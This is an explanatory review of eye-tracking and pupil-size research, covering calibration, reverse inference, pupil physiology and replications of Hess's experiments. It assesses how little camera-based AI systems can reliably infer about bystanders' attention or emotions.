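# Inferring attention and emotion from the eyes: what eye-tracking research supports, and what it means for bystanders filmed by AI systems

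## What eye trackers record and what is inferred from it

Eye tracking measures where a person's eyes point and how they move. Most modern eye trackers also record pupil size. Psychologists have recorded eye movements systematically since at least the early 1900s, at first largely to study reading, and the method is now also used in research on driving, advertising, infant development and other subjects. Many people who use it want to infer mental states, so they treat a long look as a sign of attention, or a widening pupil as a sign of effort or emotion. AI systems in cars, railway stations and smart glasses now process images of eyes too, including those of people who never agreed to it. How much such a system can reveal about one person's mind depends on what a camera can measure and on several further inferences, each of which can fail separately.

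### How a laboratory tracker works

The usual laboratory eye tracker is a video camera with an infrared lamp, whose light people cannot see. Most of the light that enters the pupil does not return to the camera, so the pupil appears as a black disc. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects a small bright spot. *RELAY* (2022), a study of one laboratory tracker, describes how the pupil moves across the image when the eye turns while the bright spot stays almost still, so the distance between them grows as the person looks further away from the tracker. A tracker that followed only the pupil would record a head movement as an eye movement, so the researcher would have to hold the person's head still.

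Software then converts that distance, in pixels, into a place in the world. Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, describe two ways to do this, using either a set of equations or a geometric model of the eye with unknowns such as the curvature of the cornea. In both cases, the missing numbers usually come from calibration. The person looks in turn at one to thirteen markers at known positions, depending on the system, and the software fits the mapping to them. In a second pass, called validation, the person looks at markers again, and the average distance between the markers and the estimated gaze gives the tracker's inaccuracy.

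Calibration matters because eyes differ in shape and size, and because people don't look exactly where their pupils point. The difference between the two directions varies from person to person, and no visible feature of the eye marks the true line of sight. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025) therefore judge that it is likely impossible to estimate accurately where someone is looking without that person's cooperation. One tracker that skips calibration had an average error of 4 degrees over 367 people, compared with about half a degree for most commercial screen-based trackers after calibration. Half a degree is about 7 millimetres on a screen 80 centimetres away, while 4 degrees at two metres is 14 centimetres, roughly the width of a face.

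Good trackers do not get more accurate than half a degree, partly because the pupil's centre drifts when the pupil changes size, and the software records this as a gaze movement even when the gaze has not moved. Hooge and colleagues measured this on three of the paper's authors, each with at least 18 years of eye-tracking experience, who rested their heads on a chin support. While each stared at one point, the screen switched between white and black to make the pupils change size. The false shift reached 2.5 to 3 degrees in two of the three and about 1.5 degrees in the other. Correcting for it reduced the scatter of repeated looks at the same marker by between 22 and 50 percent. The sample is tiny, but these participants were about as skilled and willing as participants get, so ordinary people seem unlikely to do better.

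In the same experiment, one participant's pupil shrank from about 5.5 to 3.5 millimetres over 80 looks at the same marker, although the lighting never changed. Someone inferring emotion or effort from the pupil's width at a single moment would have got a different result a few minutes later.

### What comes out of it

An eye tracker's basic output is a long table. Each row gives a horizontal position, a vertical position and a time, and some devices add pupil size (Liebling and Preibusch, 2014, *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World*). Trackers record between 30 and 2000 rows a second. Thirty is enough to identify which object someone looked at or to follow the pupil's fairly slow changes, but measuring the peak speed of an eye movement takes 200 or more. Software computes everything else from these rows.

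A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot, typically for a fifth to a third of a second, as when a driver's eyes rest on an exit sign. A saccade is the fast jump from one fixation to the next, as when the driver's eyes move from the sign to the mirror. Software identifies both by applying thresholds, such as a minimum speed or duration. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing these settings can alter the number and length of the fixations detected. Specialists also define the terms differently. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that their answers varied widely and that the differences did not correspond to background or experience.

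Pupil diameter is the width of the dark opening in the middle of the iris, which shrinks in bright light. Trackers estimate it by counting dark pixels or by fitting an ellipse to the pupil's outline. A disc looks narrower from an angle, so a person's pupils seem to shrink when they glance sideways, even if their size hasn't changed. Much of the interest in reading emotion from the eyes is based on pupil size and blinks, but the *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking* by Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) leaves both out as "incidental measurements" that are not eye tracking in the strict sense.

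The remaining terms describe the person, and the tracker does not record them. Cognitive load is how much mental effort or working memory a task takes up. Splitting a restaurant bill in one's head involves a higher load than reading the total. Arousal is how activated or alert someone is, whether the feeling is good or bad. A passenger sprinting for a train has higher arousal than one dozing in a seat. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Winning a raffle and losing a wallet may be equally arousing but have opposite valence.

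### Desktop, head-mounted and ordinary cameras

The most exact trackers film the eye while the head rests on a support. Desktop trackers without a support let the person move within a limited space in front of the screen, and head-mounted trackers, usually built as glasses, let the person walk about. Nyström and colleagues rate the expected data quality as high for trackers with a head support, medium for desktop trackers without one, and medium to low for head-mounted trackers. Glasses record where the eye points relative to the head, so a second camera films the scene ahead, including any bystanders in view. A researcher or a program then matches the gaze to objects in that film to find out what the person was looking at.

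Ordinary cameras, such as the one in a laptop, can track gaze without an infrared lamp. One family of methods, described in *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, computes gaze from landmarks such as the centre of the pupil and the corners of the eye. Another trains a neural network on many eye images to estimate gaze direction directly. Nyström and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may prove more accurate and robust, but say that researchers will struggle to find out why an estimate went wrong. In 2019, *Image based Eye Gaze Tracking and its Applications* rated visible-light trackers less accurate than infrared ones, though the software has improved since. The gap between where the pupil points and where the person looks varies from person to person, and better software does not remove it because it is not visible in the image.

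### Four steps from an image to a mind

Inferring a person's mental state from their eyes requires four steps: from the image to an eye measurement, from that measurement to a bodily or attentional state, from that state to a mental state, and from a group average to the individual. If any step fails, the claim is unsupported, even if the other steps are sound.

Estimating gaze from an image is an engineering problem, and how accurate the estimate must be depends on the question. An error of several degrees is acceptable for determining whether a driver looked left or right, but too large to support a claim about which of two neighbouring faces the driver looked at.

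Where people look usually indicates what they are attending to, but they can also attend to something without moving their eyes towards it. Many studies rely on some version of the eye-mind hypothesis, the idea that people look at whatever they are currently processing and keep looking until they have finished. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that work in many fields has produced significant evidence against strong versions of this hypothesis. In one experiment it describes, people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55 percent of trials, a participant's eyes landed on the circle, went on to the next item, and then had to come back, because they had moved on before the participant had finished processing the circle. Researchers also infer from a wider pupil that the body is more activated, but a dimmer room widens the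 pupil too.

Correctly inferring someone's attentional or bodily state does not establish their mental state. In their 2025 guide, Hooge and colleagues note that people sometimes look longer at what they like, as is commonly assumed, but also at what is cluttered, faint or hard to understand. In one study of paintings, the relation between looking and liking also depended on whether people stood in a museum or sat in a laboratory. Hooge and colleagues suggest that a simple questionnaire would probably capture appreciation or interest more easily. Workload doesn't even have an agreed definition.

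Bodily signals in general have this problem. Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony*, note that a faster heartbeat can accompany threat, joy, mental effort or temperature regulation, while a single state such as anxiety can affect several bodily systems at once. They write that nobody has clearly established a signal that accompanies one mental state and no other in every setting, and that few such signals are likely to exist. Most of their argument concerns signals that rise and fall together in two people, but they take this point from older psychological work on individuals.

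Group averages can also be a poor guide to individuals. An experiment typically shows that a measure, averaged over many people and trials, is higher in one condition than in another. That difference can be real even when individual values in the two conditions overlap so much that one value is weak evidence about a person. Similarly, an uncalibrated tracker may be accurate on average across a population but far off for a particular face.

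### Reasoning backwards

In most experiments, researchers put people into a mental state, say by giving them hard sums, and record the signs of it. A system that detects mental states has to do the reverse and infer the state from the signs. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack examined the limits of this reasoning, known as reverse inference. He was writing about brain scans, but added that inference from any observable data, including behaviour, has the same limits.

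As a piece of deductive logic the move fails. From "effort widens the pupil" and "this pupil is wide" it does not follow that the person is making an effort, because other things widen pupils. As a matter of probability it can still carry some information, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(state | sign) = P(sign | state) × P(state) / P(sign)

The left side is what the observer wants, the probability that the person is in the state given that the sign is there. P(sign | state) is how often the sign appears in people who are in the state, and this is the quantity that laboratory experiments supply. P(state) is the prior, meaning how probable the state was before anyone looked at the eyes. P(sign) is how often the sign appears for any reason at all:

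P(sign) = P(sign | state) × P(state) + P(sign | no state) × P(no state)

The last part of that sum does the damage. If the sign is common in people who are not in the state, P(sign) is large and the answer on the left shrinks, even when the sign never fails to appear in people who are. Poldrack calls the relevant property selectivity. Dividing the formula for "state" by the same formula for "no state" makes the point more plainly:

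odds of the state after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | state) / P(sign | no state)

The sign itself contributes only the Bayes factor, the fraction at the end. Poldrack cites a convention that treats a factor below 3 as weak evidence, one from 3 to 10 as moderate, and one above 10 as strong. In a laboratory, the odds before the sign is observed come from the task, and an experimenter can raise them by choosing a task that almost certainly produces the state in question. On the street, there is no assigned task to set those odds.

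### Volunteer, wearer and bystander

A laboratory volunteer has agreed to take part, sits still, looks at calibration markers, and can describe the experience afterwards. The researcher controls the lighting and the tasks. Someone wearing a device such as smart glasses has usually accepted its terms and may have calibrated it, but wears it in changing light during everyday activities. A bystander is a person whose eyes or face a system captures without their agreement. One pair of smart glasses can involve both a wearer and a bystander, because such devices collect information about their users and their surroundings (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*). None of these people can easily opt out by changing how they behave, since people have only partial control over their gaze and almost none over their pupils (Liebling and Preibusch).

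Of these three people, the volunteer supplied nearly all the evidence, including the accuracy figures, the search experiment and the looking times for paintings. Research on wearable trackers comes closer to the wearer's situation, although its participants are normally volunteers too. That research supports the step from image to measurement reasonably well. It supports the later steps best indoors because, as Hooge and colleagues note in the 2025 guide, changing light outdoors makes it difficult to study the smaller pupil changes that come with workload.

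Even the step from image to measurement is hard to test for a bystander. Researchers can't directly know where someone is looking, so they normally measure accuracy by asking a person to look at a target and checking how far off the estimate is. The resulting figure describes people who looked where they were told. The steps to attention and to a mental state need their own check, either a task that produces the state or a report from the person, and a passer-by provides neither. For the step from group to individual, a researcher can compare a volunteer's results across a hundred trials, and a device can compare its wearer's data with last week's, but for a stranger there may be only a few seconds of video and no earlier measurement to compare them with.

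## Why the pupil changes size

Two muscles in the iris set the width of the pupil. The sphincter circles the pupil and narrows it when it contracts. The dilator's fibres run outward like the spokes of a wheel and widen the pupil by pulling on its edge. The pupil's diameter can range from about 2 to 8 millimetres, according to *Pupillometry*, a review by Mathôt (2018). Its area, and therefore the amount of light it lets in, is about sixteen times as large at its widest as at its narrowest.

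The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, controls both muscles. Its parasympathetic branch, which keeps the body steady at rest, supplies the sphincter. Its sympathetic branch, which drives the fight-or-flight response, supplies the dilator, so pupils tend to be small in a relaxed person and large in an agitated one. The sphincter is the stronger muscle, as Larsen and Waters note in *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation* (2018), so a pupil can widen because the sphincter relaxes as well as because the dilator contracts.

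A camera records only the combined effect of the sphincter and dilator muscles on pupil size. Researchers can separate their effects by testing people in a dark room, which reduces activity in the sphincter's nerves, or by using drugs to block one muscle's signals. In experiments described in *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data*, the sphincter relaxed first, 600 to 900 milliseconds after an alerting stimulus, and the dilator's contribution came at about 1,200 milliseconds.

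### Light, distance and arousal

The largest everyday changes come from light. Receptors in the retina send signals to the midbrain, which passes them through a cluster of nerve cells behind the eye to the sphincter. In recordings Mathôt made of his own pupils, the pupil began to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a screen lit up and reached its smallest size by about 1.5 seconds. After ten seconds of light, it took many seconds of darkness to widen again, and after intense blue light a slight narrowing can last for minutes. So when someone walks out of the sun into a station, their pupils keep widening for a while, whatever they are thinking about.

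Pupils also narrow when people look at something close. Mathôt tested this by shifting gaze from a point two metres away to one ten centimetres away when a sound played. The pupil began to narrow after about 0.6 seconds, which includes the time needed to hear the sound and refocus, and finished by about 2 seconds. It widened again over roughly 2 seconds when the gaze returned to the far point. People look up from their phones all day, and their pupils probably widen a little each time, though phones are rarely held as close as ten centimetres.

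Psychologists are interested in how the pupil widens with arousal or mental effort. A sudden sound or movement causes a quick dilation that peaks within 0.5 to 1 second and fades. This dilation is part of a general reaction in which the head turns, the muscles tense and the heart slows. Effort and longer-lasting arousal produce a slower dilation that continues as long as they do. Mathôt cites the physiologist Loewenfeld, who wrote in 1958 that an agitated person may blush or turn pale, but the pupils always dilate.

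This consistency makes the pupil attractive as a sign of arousal, but it also makes very different experiences look alike in the pupil. The systematic review *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* lists concentrating, lying, learning something, and seeing something pleasant or unpleasant among the things that widen the pupil. Mathôt considers attempts to link this response to any specific thought process "doomed to fail", unless the link is through mental effort.

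Mental activity can also make the pupil smaller. In one of Mathôt's experiments, people kept their eyes on the centre of a display that was bright on one side and dark on the other, while a voice told them which side to attend to. Their pupils were smaller when they attended to the bright side. Researchers have used this effect to tell from a single trial, with about 90 percent accuracy, whether someone was attending to something bright or dark. That is unusually accurate for one person and one trial, but it works because the experimenter built the display and knew that only two answers were possible.

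### Telling effort from light

Light can move the pupil through most of its six-millimetre range. A hard calculation in a laboratory usually widens it by a few tenths of a millimetre at most. The pupil also fluctuates without any outside cause, and *Leber congenital amaurosis caused by Lebercilin (LCA5) mutation*, a clinical study of an inherited eye disease, takes 0.3 millimetres as the limit of these fluctuations. A typical effect of mental effort can therefore be smaller than them, which is one reason researchers average over many trials.

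Some dilations with a mental cause are large. Mathôt points to an early experiment in which arousing pictures changed the pupil's diameter by 20 percent, and suspects that real fear would have a stronger effect than anything psychologists are willing to use in experiments. But a change in lighting can have an effect of that size on someone who feels nothing in particular.

Keeping the light constant is hard because the eye's movements change how much light reaches the retina. In *Cognitive and Ocular Factors Jointly Determine Pupil Responses under Equiluminance*, Knapen, de Gee and colleagues (2016) played sounds to people looking at an unchanging picture. Surprising sounds affected the pupil, but blinks and eye movements had larger effects. Everyone blinks and moves their eyes, so these effects are present in any ordinary video of a face.

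Small details of a display can also affect pupil size. In *Associations Between Blunted Pupillary Constriction and Dilation in Individuals with Schizophrenia*, researchers measured how far people's pupils widened as they prepared for a task. After the analysis, they noticed that a ring on the screen had shrunk from 2.5 to 1.5 percent of the screen's size just as the preparation began. This made the screen slightly darker, so they tested five more people to check whether the change in light had caused part of the widening.

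Software also cannot isolate effort by subtracting a standard response to light, because the effects of light and effort on the pupil interact. *Pharmacological Isolation of Cognitive Components Influencing the Pupillary Light Reflex* reports that a demanding arithmetic task made the pupil larger to begin with and weakened its constriction to light. *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* found that the brightness of the set-up could change how much people's pupils widened as they strained to follow speech in background noise.

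### The locus coeruleus

Much of the scientific interest in pupil size comes from its connection to the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. Its neurons send fibres through much of the brain and release the chemical messenger noradrenaline (norepinephrine). They become more active when an animal wakes up, feels pain or meets something new. The nucleus can widen the pupil by activating the path to the dilator. Mathôt describes a second route, in which the nucleus inhibits the neurons that drive the sphincter, but Larsen and Waters call a direct connection for this second route controversial.

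The locus coeruleus is deep in the brain and very hard to record from, but anyone with a camera can film a pupil. If pupil size rises and falls with locus coeruleus activity, it offers an easy way to track that activity in healthy people. The adaptive-gain theory, an influential theory from 2005, made this especially appealing by proposing that the locus coeruleus has two modes. In the "phasic" mode, moderate background activity with strong bursts supports concentration on one task, while in the "tonic" mode, high background activity with weak bursts goes with distraction and a search for something better to do. Psychologists began to use pupil size as evidence of which mode a person was in.

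Direct evidence for the connection came in 2016, when a team that included Siddhartha Joshi and Joshua Gold reported recordings from single neurons in rhesus macaques. Larsen and Waters recount that neurons in the locus coeruleus tended to fire, on average, 335 milliseconds before the pupil widened, and that stimulating the nucleus electrically widened the pupil after about half a second. In people, brain scans have shown activity in the area around the nucleus rising along with pupil size.

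In the same monkey recordings, the link between firing and pupil size was not unique to the locus coeruleus. The team found similar relations in other regions, including the superior and inferior colliculi, midbrain structures involved in reacting to sights and sounds, and part of the cingulate cortex. The link was less reliable in some of these regions. Larsen and Waters also consider half a second rather slow for a direct path from the locus coeruleus to the iris. A third brain region might be driving both the locus coeruleus and the pupil.

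Locus coeruleus activity can also change without a comparable change in pupil size. Yang, Bari and colleagues (2021), in *Locus coeruleus spiking differently correlates with S1 cortex activity and pupil diameter*, recorded both in mice that had learned to lick when they felt a touch on a whisker. A tone announced each trial. The locus coeruleus neurons fired about as strongly in response to the tone as when the mice licked, but the pupil widened by a median of only 0.003 millimetres in response to the tone, compared with 0.027 millimetres when they licked. Over whole sessions, the average peak correlation between a neuron's firing and pupil size was 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match.

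### How much one dilation reveals

Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*, tested how well pupil size predicts the activity of locus coeruleus neurons from moment to moment. They used a similar whisker task and made 19 recordings in seven mice, each time filming the pupil while recording from one neuron. To be sure they had the right neurons, they used mice whose locus coeruleus cells fire in response to blue light.

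On average, the more spikes (electrical impulses) a burst of neural firing contained, the wider the pupil became, with a peak 2.5 to 4 seconds later. A straight line described this relation reasonably well in 13 of the 19 recordings, but among those 13, the amount of widening per additional spike varied more than fourfold.

To test prediction, the researchers calculated how well an ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the data, could tell the pupil's response to a burst of a given size from a pupil size picked at random. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They set the threshold for acceptable accuracy at about 0.75, which means that the observer, shown one of each, would identify the right one three times out of four. Only bursts of at least five or six spikes reached the threshold, and these made up fewer than 10 percent of all bursts.

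The researchers also tested the opposite inference, from the pupil to the brain, which is the one a camera-based system has to make. They located each dilation in the film and counted the spikes that occurred 2 to 4 seconds before it. Larger dilations followed more spikes on average, but dilations of similar size followed very different numbers of spikes. Dilation size predicted the number of spikes well only for dilations larger than about 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, which again accounted for fewer than 10 percent of events.

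One neuron may not represent the whole nucleus, so the team also used light to activate what they estimated to be hundreds of neurons at once. They collected 68 sessions from eight mice and compared pairs of sessions in which the same mouse received identical stimulation and started with a similar pupil size. The pupil's response often differed significantly between the paired sessions, even in some pairs only four to six hours apart. Stronger stimulation and anaesthesia did not remove the variation.

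Five neurons that the team tracked across sessions responded about equally each time, which suggests that the variation arose somewhere between the nucleus and the iris. But five is a small sample, and stimulating neurons with light makes them fire in unison, which they may not do naturally. Some of the variation seems to depend on the animal's state, because in nine recordings from four mice, the relation between firing and pupil size changed with how often the mice detected the touch and how biased they were towards licking.

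The journal published a reviewer's objection alongside *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*. Many neurons and behaviours influence the pupil, and the team had not simultaneously recorded influences other than the locus coeruleus. The reviewer argued that the experiment therefore could not show how good a readout the pupil might become once researchers accounted for them. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it offers little help to someone who has only a video of an eye, because that person has not measured the other influences either. Megemont and colleagues say that averaging over many similar responses would predict the neurons' activity much better.

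Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026), in *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy*, tested whether the pupil reveals which of the adaptive-gain theory's two modes is active. They measured how background activity relates to the response to an event, both in the neurons and in the pupil. If the pupil revealed the mode, the relation in one should have predicted the relation in the other. In awake monkeys, neither predicted the other. Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2016 recordings, which helped establish the link between the pupil and the neurons.

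### Many causes, one pupil

Other brain systems also widen the pupil. Neurons that release acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, are active during dilation too, and Larsen and Waters conclude that pupil size is probably an unreliable measure of either messenger. Grujic, Tesmer and colleagues (2023), in *Control and coding of pupil size by hypothalamic orexin neurons*, studied mouse orexin neurons, which help regulate sleep and the search for rewards. Stimulating these neurons widened the pupil, and faster stimulation widened it more. Mice without them had smaller pupils at rest but not while running, presumably because other systems took over. Across the mice, pupil size followed the activity of these neurons about as closely as it followed activity in the locus coeruleus.

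Light, viewing distance and the task can all change pupil size, so a single dilation does not identify its cause and is only weak evidence for any particular one. Unless someone holds all three constant, an observer has to guess among the possible causes.

Some causes of pupil change have nothing to do with the scene. Larsen and Waters list several drugs that change pupil size, including LSD and scopolamine, which widen it, and metergoline, which narrows it. The eye drops that clinics use before an eye examination act directly on the iris, probably without involving the brain. Caffeine makes people more alert, so strong coffee is likely to widen the pupils too.

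Older people tend to have smaller pupils, and their pupils take longer to start responding to light. A system that compared a stranger's pupils with a population average could wrongly judge an older person to be calm or tired.

Tiredness makes pupils smaller and less steady. Mathôt describes a study in which alert people had large, stable pupils. As they grew tired, their pupils shrank and began to widen and narrow in cycles lasting from several seconds to a minute. A second study found that these fluctuations were most likely when people had nothing to do, and mostly stopped when they were given a task such as mental arithmetic. The pupils of a passenger waiting for a late train at the end of the day are therefore likely to widen and narrow by themselves, and a camera could easily record one of these widenings as interest or alarm.

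## Laboratory experiments on pupil dilation

A pupil can dilate for many reasons, so psychologists studying one of them try to hold the others constant. They measure the pupil just before a stimulus or task and again afterwards, then average the difference over many trials. This difference is called the task-evoked pupil response. Much of the research goes back to two papers that the psychologist Eckhard Hess and his colleague James Polt published in Science, one in 1960 on interest and one in 1964 on mental arithmetic. Their claim about arithmetic has held up well, but most of their claim about interest has not.

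### Interest and attraction

For their 1960 paper, Hess and Polt showed five pictures to four men and two women. A control slide with numbers on it came before each picture, and they compared average pupil size during the two slides. The men's pupils grew by 18 percent in area when they looked at a partly naked woman, compared with 5 percent for the women. The women's pupils grew by 20 percent at a partly naked man, 25 percent at a mother with a baby and 17 percent at a baby alone, while the men's grew by 7, 5 and 0 percent. The sexes responded about equally to a landscape. Hess and Polt concluded that men and women differed in what interested them, with "no overlap between sexes".

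Hess's findings quickly reached the public. He kept more than 100 newspaper items about them, and in 1965 *Attitude and Pupil Size*, in Scientific American, presented the pupil's response as a measure of interest, emotion, thought processes and attitudes. Critics objected that Hess tested very few people and reported averages without statistical tests. They also suspected that brightness had caused some of the differences in pupil size. The psychologist Janisse gave the example of a picture of a white man in dark trousers. A viewer who looks at the trousers will have larger pupils than one who looks at the face, even if both are equally interested.

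De Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, repeated this experiment and four others with modern equipment. They also tried the same model of slide projector that Hess used. The screen went dark for about a second between slides, so the pupils widened and then contracted sharply when the next slide appeared. Hess had discarded the first and last second of each recording to limit this problem.

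In their first experiment, 182 engineering students looked at pictures that Hess had used and at modern equivalents. The researchers gave every picture the same average brightness, but this did not remove the effect of light. The pupils shrank soon after each picture appeared, by about 10 percent for the pictures of a man and about 5 percent for those of a mother and baby. Much of the difference was due to where people looked, since the gaze recordings showed that they had looked first at the man's bright body rather than the dark background. Across the ten pictures, the darkness of the spot people were looking at correlated at 0.89 with the change in pupil size one second later.

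Only two of the ten pictures produced a significant difference between men and women. A modern picture of a woman gave the result Hess and Polt would have expected, and a modern picture of a mother and baby gave the opposite result.

In a second experiment with 147 new participants, de Winter and colleagues switched to line drawings, which have almost no bright or dark areas. Participants' pupils widened most at drawings of naked people. Men's pupils widened by 6.2 percent in diameter at a naked woman and 4.8 percent at a naked man, while women's widened by 4.7 percent at the woman and 5.0 percent at the man. Drawings of babies, mothers and landscapes changed average pupil diameter by less than 1 percent. None of the differences between men and women was statistically significant.

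Nudity in the drawings widened viewers' pupils, but the sex of the person drawn made little difference. Aboyoun and Dabbs (1998) had earlier shown people photographs of clothed and naked people, and also found that dilation reflected general arousal and did not depend on the sex of the person pictured.

Individual responses varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's pupils would widen more at the naked woman than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58 percent of the time. De Winter and colleagues did not ask participants whom they were attracted to, so their results do not rule out a closer link between dilation and sexual orientation. But the same variation between people would make it hard to infer one person's attraction from one response. Gaze distinguished men from women somewhat better,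 because men looked longer at the naked woman's breasts (2.1 seconds versus 1.5 for women in one drawing).

Hess also tried to infer people's wishes from their pupils as they watched a television Western. He reported that in a scene where a crowd chases and catches the hero, men's pupils widened during the escape while women's narrowed. He concluded that the men liked to see the hero get away and the women liked to see him caught. De Winter and colleagues showed the same scene and found no such difference between the sexes.

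### Pleasant and unpleasant

Hess believed that pupils widen at pleasant sights and narrow at unpleasant ones. If he were right, a camera could detect valence as well as arousal. The physiologist Loewenfeld objected in 1966 that nothing except light had been shown to narrow the pupil. This was too strong, since looking at something close also narrows it, but several other researchers agreed that unpleasant things widen the pupil just as pleasant ones do.

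In a 1973 study by Libby, Lacey and Lacey, 34 people looked at 30 pictures while a camera photographed their pupils twice a second. Six clerks scored 81,600 measurements by projecting the negatives onto a wall chart. Pupils widened in response to pictures that grabbed attention, but a separate analysis of pleasantness suggested that they widened more for neutral pictures than for emotional ones.

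Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, ran a better controlled test. They showed 27 students 96 black-and-white photographs of people, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets. Earlier viewers had rated the pleasant and unpleasant pictures as equally arousing. The researchers matched the three sets for brightness and complexity. They showed each picture for six seconds, after two seconds of a plain grey image so that the students' eyes could adjust.

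The pupils first narrowed in response to the light, by about the same amount for all three sets. From about two seconds on, they were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it disappeared when the researchers compared only the more arousing half of each set. With 27 people, they could have missed a small effect of valence, but they would probably have detected the narrowing that Hess described.

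Bradley and colleagues also measured heart rate and skin conductance, an indicator of sweating. Skin conductance followed the same pattern as pupil dilation. Heart rate slowed by 1.8 beats a minute for unpleasant pictures, compared with 0.9 for pleasant and 0.8 for neutral ones, so it differed between unpleasant and pleasant pictures, while pupil dilation did not.

The researchers had matched brightness only between sets, so individual pictures still differed. Across the 96 pictures, brightness predicted pupil size much better than skin conductance did, even though the measurement started two seconds after the picture appeared. The emotional effect was detectable because differences in brightness averaged out over the 32 pictures in each set. Someone watching one person's response to one picture could not average out these differences.

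Using words avoids most of this problem, because they can all be shown in the same thin outlined letters. In the second experiment by de Winter and colleagues, arousing words such as "party", "flirt", "demon" and "sadist" widened the pupil more than calm ones such as "aroma" and "fragment".

In *Pupil size as a biomarker of cognitive (dys)functions*, Castellotti, Castaldi and colleagues review similar findings for angry faces, snakes and monetary rewards, and conclude that arousal is the most likely common factor. They are optimistic about using pupil size in clinics, for instance to help assess apathy in people with Parkinson's disease, whose pupils respond less to rewards. In such a test, the clinician chooses the reward and knows when the patient sees it.

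### Arithmetic and memory

For their 1964 paper, Hess and Polt read four multiplication problems aloud to four men and one woman. They compared each person's pupil diameter just before the question with the diameter just before the answer. The average increase was 10.8 percent for 7 × 8, 11.3 percent for 8 × 13, 18.3 percent for 13 × 14 and 21.6 percent for 16 × 23.

Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed that harder sums widen the pupil more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that readers see this by watching their eyes in a mirror while they work out 81 × 17.

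In their first experiment, De Winter and colleagues gave 182 people twelve multiplications, and participants pressed a key as soon as they had each answer. By Hess and Polt's measure, pupils widened on average by 9.1 percent for 7 × 8 and 12.5 percent for 16 × 23, so the effect was real but much smaller than in Hess and Polt's five participants. Individual responses had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two averages. A person with unusually wide pupils might therefore be doing a hard sum, or might have pupils that respond strongly to an easy one.

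The result also depended on when the researchers measured the pupils. Three seconds after the problem appeared, the pupils of people who were still calculating had widened more for the easy problems than for the hard ones (10.7 percent for 7 × 8, compared with 7.8 percent for 16 × 23). The pupil widens as a person nears the answer, which happens sooner with an easy problem. An observer who didn't know when a person had started thinking or how far they had got could easily mistake the easier task for the harder one.

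Memory tasks give the experimenter more control over timing. In *Pupil Diameter and Load on Memory* (1966), Kahneman and Jackson Beatty used strings of digits, and many laboratories still run versions of their task. The person first looks at a fixed point while the tracker records the pupil's baseline size. The digits then arrive one at a time, and the pupil widens as the person holds more of them in memory. It narrows again as the person repeats the string. The experimenter subtracts the baseline from the later measurements and averages the result across trials with strings of the same length. Longer strings produce larger average dilations.

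This is strong evidence for a link with mental work, because pupil size rises and falls with a load that the experimenter controls. Kahneman and Beatty later also found that when people had to judge which of two tones was higher, their pupils widened more as the tones became harder to tell apart.

### Effort and difficulty

The pupil might respond to how difficult a task is, or to how hard the person tries. Difficulty and effort usually rise together, but not when a task becomes impossible or the person stops caring. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* (van der Wel and van Steenbergen, 2018) reviews studies of cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal and override automatic reactions, to see which explanation fits better.

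The studies fall into three groups, each testing a different ability. One is updating, which means replacing what one holds in memory as new information comes in. In the n-back task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. The pupil gets wider as the comparison goes further back.

Pupils widen more when people switch tasks than when they repeat one, but few studies have tested this. In one study, pupil size peaked just after a switch that the experimenter imposed, but pupils began to widen a few seconds before a switch that people chose for themselves.

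Inhibition means holding back an automatic response. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue, so they have to suppress the urge to read it. Many studies have found wider pupils when the word and the ink conflict.

Some of the best evidence that pupil size reflects effort, and not only difficulty, comes from tasks that overwhelm people. One early study found that average pupil size fell below the baseline when people received more digits than they could handle. In later studies, dilation levelled off at around nine or thirteen digits in adults and about six in children. The adults' pupils then began to narrow, although the task was getting harder. If pupil size followed difficulty alone, their pupils would have kept widening or stayed wide. When the narrowing starts also seems to depend on whether people are told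 to keep rehearsing the digits, which makes sense if pupils narrow when people give up.

Effort should also improve performance, at least when success is possible. In a task where people have to look away from a target, the same person makes faster eye movements on trials where the pupil has widened more in preparation. But comparisons between people have given mixed results. In some studies of the Stroop task, the people whose pupils responded most to the conflict were also slowed most by it.

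Van der Wel and van Steenbergen suggest that these people were trying harder to make up for weaker control. That is possible, but comparisons of this kind cannot test the effort explanation if wide pupils can go with either good or bad performance. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the pupil reflects difficulty alone, but acknowledge that it is hard to draw strong conclusions. They propose experiments with tasks ranging from very easy to impossible, to see whether the pupil narrows when people stop trying.

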